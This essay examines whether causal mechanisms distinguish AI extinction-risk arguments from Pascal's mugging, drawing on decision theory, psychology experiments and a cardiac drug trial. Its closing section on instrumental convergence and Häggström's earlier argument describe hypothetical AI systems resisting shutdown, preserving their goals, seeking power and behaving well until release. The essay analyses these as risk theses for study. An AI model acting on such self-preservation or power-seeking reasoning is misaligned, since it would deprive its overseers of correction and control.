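# Do stated causal mechanisms separate AI risk arguments from Pascal's mugging?

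## Pascal's mugging and the comparison with AI risk

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger demands money, promising or threatening something enormous but giving no reason to believe it. The listener thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but a standard rule for weighing risks still says to pay, because the stakes are large enough to outweigh the tiny chance that the claim is true. Most people who consider the case conclude that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, though philosophers still disagree about where. The case is now often compared to arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, which critics say also rely almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

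A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 30% likely has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The expected value of a choice is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, so anyone who goes by expected value alone should buy it at £3. Under this rule, no probability above zero is too small to count, so a large enough prize can always make up for a chance as low as one in a trillion.

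### The dialogue and its arithmetic

The best-known version is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet and offers to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000 and declines. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, which would be a bargain at the same odds. Pascal sensibly declines again, because his credence drops as the promise grows. The wallet holds 10 livres, and a stranger in an alley is much less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

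So the mugger stops offering money. Pascal maximizes expected value, which he measures in happy days of life. He counts 2,000 days as exactly twice as good as 1,000 and recognizes no upper limit. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have the power to grant any finite amount of happiness. The only evidence is the mugger's pale face, dark eyes and black clothes. Pascal's credence in these powers is one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for the probability that the powers are real and that the mugger would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

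Only now does the mugger name a figure. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would exactly break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is 10¹⁸:

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

The wallet is worth one day, so Pascal's expected net gain is 99 days. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

The order of the questions does a lot of the work here. While the talk was of livres, Pascal could lower his credence each time the offer went up. By asking for a single credence to cover every possible promise, the mugger fixes the probability first and is then free to pick the prize. Had Pascal said one in a googol, a bigger number would have dealt with that too. (Some proposed repairs tie the two back together, so that the credence has to shrink as the promise grows.)

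Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had posted the first version two years before. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky's concern was with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe a very large number, so the value at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. People dismiss the threat, but extremely unlikely possibilities would come to dominate the decisions of a machine that applied the rule literally.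 Yudkowsky offered no solution, and said only that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars.

He later became one of the most prominent people warning of extinction from AI, so critics now use his own example against him.

### The difference from Pascal's wager

Both authors were reworking Pascal's wager, an older argument that a rational person should try to believe in God because a believer loses little if God does not exist and gains an infinite reward if God does. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so the size of the probability hardly matters. The usual objection is that many gods are possible. One might reward disbelief, or punish the worship that another demands. Since these rewards and punishments could also be infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

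Bostrom's mugger tells Pascal explicitly that the stakes are finite, so that reply doesn't work here. Finite sums cancel only if they match exactly. If paying is even slightly more likely to prevent the harm than to cause it, the calculation multiplies that slight difference by the whole vast stake. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that paying the five dollars might just as easily cause the deaths. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the fact that someone made the threat makes paying slightly more likely to prevent the deaths than to cause them. A third pointed out that if unfounded claims with big enough numbers can move a person, anyone can control what that person does.

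In arguments about AI, people use "wager" and "mugging" almost interchangeably and call both "Pascalian". The mugging is usually the closer match, because most of these arguments concern a very large but finite loss.

### The charge against AI risk arguments

The loss in AI risk arguments is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, including control over its own future. Among possible causes, the people who make these arguments worry most about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

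Some of the reasoning about AI risk resembles the mugger's. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1% is a supposition, and Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be.

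Others count everyone who might ever live, which produces numbers like the mugger's. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), who collects and criticizes examples of such reasoning, quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)* a blogger who gives a 0.01% chance to a future containing 10⁵² happy people. On that basis, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would add 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

People often give the same name to a different objection, which is that no observation would ever count against the belief. This objection doesn't depend on the probability being small. The writer Cory Doctorow raises it in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after sharing a stage with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Bengio had insisted that the possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow recognized this as Pascal's wager and asked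 how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. He argues that more than $1.4 trillion of spending has not produced a godlike machine, and that a believer can always say the next few trillion will. That money went into building AI, so his argument applies better to the investors than to Bengio.

"Pascalian", then, covers two charges. The smallness charge is that the probability is too small to act on. The groundlessness charge is that the probability comes from reasoning alone, with no track record behind it, and that nobody should make policy on that basis, whatever the number is. The original wager is open to both. Pascal argues from premises alone, without evidence about God, to a demand on the reader's whole way of life.

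### Why a larger number answers only one of them

Defenders of AI risk arguments usually reply that the probabilities involved aren't tiny, and this is a good reply. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then argued that the risk still mattered because septillions of people might live later. Brennan's own estimate is perhaps 1%, roughly the share of people who have schizophrenia or red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

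People also act on much smaller probabilities. The forum post *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. Some thinkers have proposed cutoffs below which a probability can be ignored. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet put the cutoff at around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at around one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Monton's cutoff would have let Pascal refuse the mugger, but only because the probability Pascal assigned was five times smaller. All of these cutoffs are far below 1%, so the objection that the probability is too small fails against people who hold credences like Irving's or Brennan's. It still applies to the blogger's one part in 10²⁰, and Thorstad adds that a case built on several disputed claims about the far future, as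 well as disputed moral theory, can fall below even Monton's cutoff. Separately, the chance that one person's effort changes the outcome may be tiny even when the risk itself is large.

None of this answers the objection that AI risk estimates are groundless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that objection most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They imagine announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. People would ask for evidence rather than take the estimate seriously because it was high. A probability alone gives no reason to believe it, and a high one is as easy to make up as a low one.

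Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: induction, deduction and subjective judgment. Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a frequency, as past accidents do for car insurance. Human extinction through AI has no such class. Deduction needs a theory from which the probability follows. Asteroid strikes are a rare case of a catastrophe whose probability can be estimated by combining the two. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives the size at which dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development, so only subjective judgment remains, and people's judgments differ widely. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median expert forecaster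 at 0.38%, while the high end of the first group and the low end of the second differed by a factor of at least 100. Both medians are far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but nothing in the record shows whose estimates to believe.

There is little dispute about the state of the evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and that experts therefore give their best guesses, but concludes that analysts should add other ways of expressing uncertainty. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a stricter argument from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, that claims nobody can test are closer to religion than to science and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof.

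If a defender tells any of these critics that the probability is really 10%, they can question that number too. The exchange then tends to become circular. The sceptic asks where the percentages come from, the defender lists eminent scientists who share them, and the sceptic questions the scientists' motives. Thorstad calls one move in this exchange the "nontrivial probability gambit": a defender whose claim lacks evidence replies that it surely deserves a probability of 1%, and that 1% is enough. Thorstad argues that anyone could say the same about an absurd hypothesis, such as that everyone in the future will have to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible if true, but Thorstad would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of those Thorstad criticised, replied under the post that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works,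 and that the carols hypothesis is far less credible than the claims at issue. That seems right about the carols, but it is a judgment of relative plausibility, and Thorstad was asking for an argument to support such judgments.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI would make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would. The charge of groundlessness is therefore a reason to reject the 10% estimate, but not a reason to replace it with one in a million.

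### The defenders' reply

Some defenders do not try to supply the grounds. Yetter-Chappell's *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026) offers an "ultra-minimal" case based on three claims: nothing in principle prevents artificial superintelligence, a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Readers who share those credences may find this sufficient, but those who ask where the credences come from will find little explanation, since the case does not depend on any particular account of how the catastrophe would happen.

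Most defenders of AI risk arguments answer the comparison by giving a mechanism, an account of the causal steps that lead to an outcome, specific enough that people can check some of them. The mugger gives no evidence and no account of how the claim would come true. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) disclaims wager-type arguments and says that by a "nonzero" risk he means something in the region of 10% over the next hundred years. In support, he argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to that goal. Other defenders add that training can give a system a goal its developers never intended. They divide the path to catastrophe into steps like these, put a probability on each step and multiply.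 They argue that this separates their case from the mugger's because the resulting probability is not tiny and does not rest on anyone's say-so. If they are right, the mechanism gives the AI estimate some of the support that physics gives estimates of asteroid risk. But the asteroid estimates also draw on thousands of observed impacts, and a causal story can be detailed, and checkable in places, without fixing a probability to within a factor of a hundred.

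## What a stated mechanism adds to a claim

How far a causal story should move anyone's credence depends on the evidence that comes with it. The usual tool for working this out is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1:1000 mean one chance that a claim is true for every thousand that it is false, a probability of just under 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To take account of the evidence, a person multiplies:

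odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 10 raises odds of 1:1000 to 1:100. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence feels, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### The mugger's evidence

A liar who wanted Pascal's wallet would describe the same magic powers, and promise as many happy days, as a genuine operator from the Seventh Dimension. The speech distinguishes the mugger from strangers who say nothing, but it doesn't help Pascal tell a genuine operator from a liar. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and Pascal should believe in the powers about as much after hearing it as before. The mugger can raise the promise at will, so a bigger number adds no evidence. If anything, it counts against the mugger, since a liar can promise any amount.

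Suppose another claim also starts at 1:1000 but comes with a mechanism that, if real, should produce three observable early events. Each event has a 50% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so observing it gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If all three happen and they are independent, the ratios multiply to 125, and the odds rise from 1:1000 to 1:8, a probability of about 11%. If none happens, each absence has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, and the odds fall to about 1:5,800. Unlike the mugger's speech, a mechanism of this kind gives the claim a test it could fail.

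The predictions have to be independent of one another, both if the claim is true and if it is false. If the three observations are the same fact described in three ways, their combined ratio is only 5, and the odds reach 1:200. Even a ratio of 125 would leave an extremely improbable claim very unlikely, since it would raise Pascal's probability of one in a quadrillion to about one in 8 trillion.

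Much larger ratios are ordinary, though. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) gives the example of flipping a coin 20 times. Any particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a million beforehand, yet someone who watches the flips and writes them down ends up almost certain of the sequence. Good evidence can therefore justify believing something that started out very improbable, but the mugger hasn't offered any.

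### Penalties on large claims

One natural response to Pascal's mugging is to lower the credence as the promise grows. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* attributes this suggestion to Peter Baumann and rejects it. It argues that the mugger's magic would supply ten quadrillion days as easily as ten, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the magic exists, not on the number of days. In a sense the mugger has named a mechanism, but it has no parts that anyone could check. A commenter replied that the content of the promise plainly does matter, since Pascal might put the chance at 80% if the mugger promised only to do a card trick. That seems right, but it shows only that credence falls as the promise grows, not that it falls fast enough to stop the mugging.

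Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show how awkward this gets. Pascal proposes a formula in which the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to the days promised. The mugger then produces a Boss, who will back any promise of x days with 2ˣ more muggers making the same promise, and the expected value grows without limit again. Pascal switches to a steeper formula. The mugger asks what reason he has for it, apart from wanting to keep the wallet, and he has none. (Hiller and Hasan's own way out is to set the mugger's reward against the many equally improbable rewards that might come to Pascal if he refuses.)

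Pascal needs a penalty that has some independent justification. The formal Occam's razor that worried Yudkowsky in 2007 supplies a complexity penalty, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. The description has to be a computer program, so "Thor did it" is a complex explanation of lightning even though it is short in English. A program that simulated Thor's mind would be far longer than one that simulated the equations of electromagnetism. Yudkowsky thinks this penalty can deal with Bostrom's mugger, since he would give less than one chance in 10¹⁸ to a stranger having the powers the mugger claims. It still fails if the mugger names a number like a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), which is huge but easy to describe.

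The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different penalty, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Suppose that the fate of X people really does hang on one person's decision. Very few people can be in that position compared with the X whose fate is at stake, so someone picked at random from everyone who ever exists has a chance of only about 1 in X of occupying it. The starting probability of having that much influence should therefore be about 1/X, and in the expected value the X cancels:

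(1/X × likelihood ratio) × X lives = likelihood ratio, in lives

Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger, when refused, tears open the sky. Yudkowsky puts the likelihood ratio of this sight at a billion or more. Paying five dollars then has an expected value of at least a billion lives. That value is exactly proportional to the strength of the evidence, so it would be the same if the mugger had named a far larger number.

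The leverage penalty comes close to what defenders of AI risk arguments want, because it cancels the size of the stakes and leaves the case to depend on its evidence. But it doesn't fully solve the mugging. A bare assertion has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so paying the mugger five dollars still saves one life on average, which is well worth the money. In Yudkowsky's version, the victim even bargains the price down to a penny. He concludes that the leverage penalty needs a complexity penalty alongside it.

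### When a penalty forces someone to reject good evidence

A person who applies the leverage penalty to a googolplex lives can never come to believe that they can save them. Yudkowsky's most generous estimate is that a century of human experience could not supply a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10²⁶, while believing the claim would require one of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. In his dialogue, the victim sees the sky torn open and still says the evidence isn't enough.

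The penalty also causes problems in cases without a mugger. A few days later the victim, who works at a physics institute, hears that a colleague has found simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, and anyone alive now who helps to prevent or cause human extinction would affect them all. The penalty makes that almost impossible, so the victim has to tell the colleague that the equations are wrong, even though they fit all the data.

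Yudkowsky's first answer is that the difficulty arises only with absurdly large numbers. He roughly estimates that the reachable universe could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The prior probability that the 10¹¹ or so people who have ever lived are responsible for all of it would be around 10⁻⁶⁸. Evidence can overcome this low prior, because almost everything a person sees and remembers is far more probable for someone on early Earth than for someone in the distant future. A skeptic may point out that this evidence shows only where a person is in history, not whether a particular argument about extinction is sound. The reasoning also assumes that the experiences are what they seem and that few simulated people have identical ones.

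Yudkowsky's other answer is that nobody should trust a tiny probability so rigidly. If someone gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favors it by ten billion to one, they should suspect a mistake in the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ rather than simply update to 10⁻⁹⁰. The mugger cannot exploit this by asking the victim to imagine the sky tearing and pay on that basis, because the victim has to actually see the evidence. Yudkowsky offered all this as his best current idea and described the problem as still wide open.

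### Treating an estimate as a rough measurement

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second average more and choose that restaurant. Karnofsky argues that people should treat estimates of how much good an action does the same way. These estimates are measurements with errors, and the larger the error, the more weight people should give to what they already knew about actions in general.

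His model uses bell curves. Let experience suggest that actions have a value of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and let someone estimate the value of a new action at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule weights the two sources of information by the inverse of their variances, which gives

adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. An estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. The mugger's claim has so little evidence behind it that its error, s, is as large as the claimed value, X, so the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. Beyond a modest size, a larger promise is therefore worth less. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of assuming a 99.99% chance that the whole argument is wrong. That only divides the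 prize by 10,000, and the mugger can more than offset this by promising a prize over 10,000 times as large.

In this model, a mechanism with real checks helps by reducing s, the error on the estimate. If s falls to 0.5 for that estimate of 10, the adjusted value rises to 8.

The weak point is the bell curve, which gives a value ten standard deviations above average a probability of about 10⁻²³ before anyone has made a claim, so much of the skepticism is assumed from the start. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting under the post, accepted the general method but said the right curve for the mugger's case has a different shape. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumptions matter even for ordinary charities. Starting from an estimate of $100 per life saved, he got an expected cost for a typical charity of $4,500 or $260, depending only on how widely he assumed charities vary.

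*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, also allows for error, here in Pascal's own judgment of tiny probabilities, but gets a weaker result. In the simplest version, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. When he thinks he has met one of the more honest kind, he should cut his estimate roughly in half. That is enough to refuse an offer worth 1.5 times the wallet but not one worth 100 times. Larger errors justify a larger cut, but the cut is always finite, so a big enough offer will always outweigh it. GiveWell's model avoids this only because its error grows with the claim.

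Karnofsky said in a later exchange that he had not ruled out all charities that work on existential risk, as some readers had thought. His adjustment rules out a charity that relies on a mugging-type argument instead of a strong argument that it will make a difference, but not one that makes a strong overall case for its likely impact. His critics agreed with this but disagreed with him about how strong the case has to be.

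### Stories and outcomes

Whether a plausible mechanism amounts to a strong case is harder to say, because probability theory can seem to give two answers. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen is never higher than the probability of either one. A catastrophe by one particular route therefore can't be more probable than a catastrophe by any route, and each step a defender adds to the story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. But an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge's main girder has good reason to think a collapse more likely.

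The conjunction rule compares two claims on the same evidence, so both can become more probable when someone learns something new. Before inspecting the bridge, the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious crack, a 50% chance that a cracked bridge will fall this year and a 1% chance that a sound one will. The probability that the bridge has a crack and falls is then 5%, and the probability that it falls at all is 5.9%. The story with the crack is less probable than the fall alone, consistent with the rule. When the engineer finds the crack, both probabilities rise to 50%.

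People can also learn something from an argument alone, because nobody sees all the consequences of what they already believe. Yudkowsky's example is a mathematician who gives a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then sees a clever intermediate result that probably follows from the axioms and clearly implies the theorem. The mathematician now gives 90% to the two together, which is more than the theorem alone had before. But the mathematician would now give the theorem itself at least 90% too. Likewise, a person who had never considered why an AI system might resist being switched off can reasonably become more worried about AI risk on hearing a reason.

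But a clever person can produce a plausible story about almost anything, whereas nobody can produce a crack or a proof on demand. If advocates would have come up with an equally plausible account of AI destroying humanity even if AI were going to be harmless, the existence of the account has a likelihood ratio near 1, like the mugger's speech. The account counts as evidence only if it survives criticism or tests that a false account would probably have failed.

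### How causal detail affects people's judgment

People often fail to notice that adding detail to a story makes it less probable. In April 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates in British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although an earthquake in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

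Professionals made the same mistake. That July, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, the researchers put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, to both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland happening.

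Defenders of mechanisms can fairly reply that each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked. In that case the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the story did what a good mechanism should do. But people also make the same mistake when they compare both versions themselves. Tversky and Kahneman described a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia, and asked 115 students which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second. When the researchers gave the age to another man, Mr. G., and so removed the causal link, the share fell to 29%. Some psychologists have since argued that people take "probable" to mean something looser than the mathematical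 term. That may explain part of the effect, but Tversky and Kahneman also found it in bets on rolls of a die, where the word did not appear.

The experiment closest to the AI case tested the effect of adding a motive. Students ranked the likelihood of several possibilities about Mr. P., a mild-mannered businessman under police investigation. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% of a different group ranked it above drug addiction. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive tends to make an event seem more likely when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not something people would have thought of unprompted. Arguments that an AI system would seek power as a means to some harmless-looking goal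 fit that description well. This doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to distrust the feeling of suddenly understanding why the catastrophe would happen.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be very misleading as the main way of estimating its probability. The bias they describe can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. People tend to overrate a plan that needs a series of likely steps to go right, compared with the many unlikely ways it could fail. Someone confident that a careful safety plan will work may be making this mistake.

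### A heart drug with a plausible mechanism

Doctors have sometimes acted on a mechanism before running a rigorous test. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, which can develop into a chaotic heart rhythm and cause sudden death. Large studies had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular heart rhythms (Leefmann 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed these drugs widely, believing they would save lives.

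The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to find out whether they did. The researchers gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and kept the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs controlled. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

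Much of the mechanism was sound. Extra beats are associated with sudden death, and the researchers had confirmed that the drugs suppressed them in every patient they randomized. The mistake was to infer that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that even a true description of a mechanism isn't evidence that a treatment works. To count as evidence, an inference has to cover all the relevant mechanisms and what the treatment does to each of them, and a drug that suppresses one kind of irregular beat may also affect the heart in other ways. Howick gives other examples of the error, including bloodletting and hormone replacement therapy. They show that it is easy to make, but not how often mechanistic reasoning fails, and Howick thinks such reasoning should count as evidence where people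 can overcome its problems.

The philosopher Bennett Holman reads the CAST case differently. On his account, which Leefmann adopts, experts already disagreed about the drugs. At a conference to decide what evidence regulators should require, a chairman with drug-company support steered the discussion away from criticism and towards accepting the suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence. The companies then promoted researchers who agreed and circulated favorable studies to doctors. If Holman is right, we learn less from the case about mechanisms in general than about why this one seemed so well established. The companies had reason to promote the mechanism whether or not the drugs saved lives, so its popularity was weak evidence for it. Anyone weighing a causal story about AI can likewise ask whether the people telling it would have reason to spread it even if it were false. These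 people include companies with reasons to call AI safe and campaigners with reasons to call it dangerous.

### Predictions before the catastrophe

Doctors could discover their mistake by comparing two groups of patients, and could then stop the trial. Nobody can compare worlds that built advanced AI with worlds that did not, so any check on the mechanism has to come before the final step. Some critics therefore demand early predictions from people who are very confident of catastrophe. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid strike can say where in the sky to look for the asteroid tonight. The critics argue that someone who understands artificial minds well enough to put the chance of disaster at 99% should also be able to predict something unusual about AI well before the disaster.

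Defenders reply that they have made such predictions. Some of them expected general, goal-directed AI within their lifetimes when most people thought it was impossible or very remote. They add that their opponents should also have to make predictions. People who expect the same powerful systems but a good outcome have often made no distinctive predictions either, and in that case observations so far can't settle which side is right.

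A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one view over another. The early forecast of powerful AI has a high ratio against the view that such systems would never exist, but a ratio of about 1 against the view that they will exist and do no harm, since people on both sides of that dispute expected powerful AI. The forecast therefore supports one step of the argument and leaves the later, more disputed steps as uncertain as they were. Where neither side has made a prediction that the other would reject, credences should not change.

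For those later steps, defenders rely on the mechanisms of power-seeking and unintended goals. If these mechanisms are real, systems too weak to do much damage should show some sign of them. A useful prediction would specify in advance which systems should show the behavior, under what conditions and how often, and it would have to be one that people who expect AI to stay harmless consider unlikely. Suppose both sides agree that a test has an 80% chance of revealing such behavior if the mechanism is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Finding the behavior multiplies the odds that the mechanism is real by 4, and failing to find it in a fair test divides them by 4. Defenders can therefore count a positive result as evidence only if they would lower their estimate after a negative one.

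## Instrumental convergence: why many goals might lead to power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake, would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A robot whose final goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, and the same is true of a system whose final goal is to make paperclips. Both therefore have a reason to stay on, although nobody gave them survival as a goal. Many arguments that a misaligned AI would be dangerous, and not merely useless, depend on this kind of reasoning.

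### What the thesis covers

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". He argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue about Pascal, gave a more cautious version in 2012. He argued that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. "A wide range" allows for exceptions, such as a system whose only goal is to do nothing. Neither paper put much emphasis on power itself. Later writers grouped these intermediate goals together as power-seeking, since each helps an agent achieve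 its final goal.

In his version of the argument, Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026) treats these as separate claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

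The whole path from having a goal to disempowering humanity has at least seven steps:

1. The system has goals and chooses actions that further them. Both versions of the thesis assume this.
2. More power would make the system more likely to achieve its goals. This is the core of the thesis.
3. The system therefore seeks power. Bostrom infers this from step 2.
4. It seeks enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and nothing else it values holds it back.
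5. Its developers fail to notice or remove the tendency, and put the system to use anyway.
6. The system gets the power it seeks, despite human opposition.
7. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Steps 4 to 7 need separate arguments, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey several. A system might gain power because it is far more capable than people at useful tasks, or because many copies of it work together. People might also hand over control voluntarily, as militaries might with drones. Companies and governments might release a dangerous system because they are racing one another, or because it behaves well until it is released.

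### The theorem in a small example

The best-known attempt to prove part of this is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019). Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a hallway with doors to rooms B, C and D. The agent will stay for good in whichever room it enters, and it cares only about which room that is. An observer who doesn't know what the agent values treats all 24 ways of assigning the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms as equally likely. An optimal agent goes to the room worth 4. That room is A in 6 of the assignments and B, C or D in the other 18, so going right is best three times in four. With 99 rooms off the hallway, it would be best 99 times in 100.

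Whenever room A has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of room B, C or D makes going right the best choice. Each assignment of rewards that favors the left door therefore has three counterparts that favor the right. The general theorem applies the same idea to agents that keep moving between states, collecting rewards and giving less weight to later ones. Roughly, if action X leaves open a relabeled copy of everything that action Y leaves open, then at least as many relabelings of the rewards favor X as favor Y.

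Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to do well across the rewards an agent might turn out to have:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the value of the best plan starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent already has it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, and E is the average over possible rewards. If the rewards in the example are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of being in room A is 1/2. The power of being in the hallway is 3/4, because the best of three random draws averages 3/4.

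Room A could also represent being switched off. A system that is off has no further options, so models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. For most rewards, the best choice is then to avoid that state. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this sort would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents that give enough weight to the distant future would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

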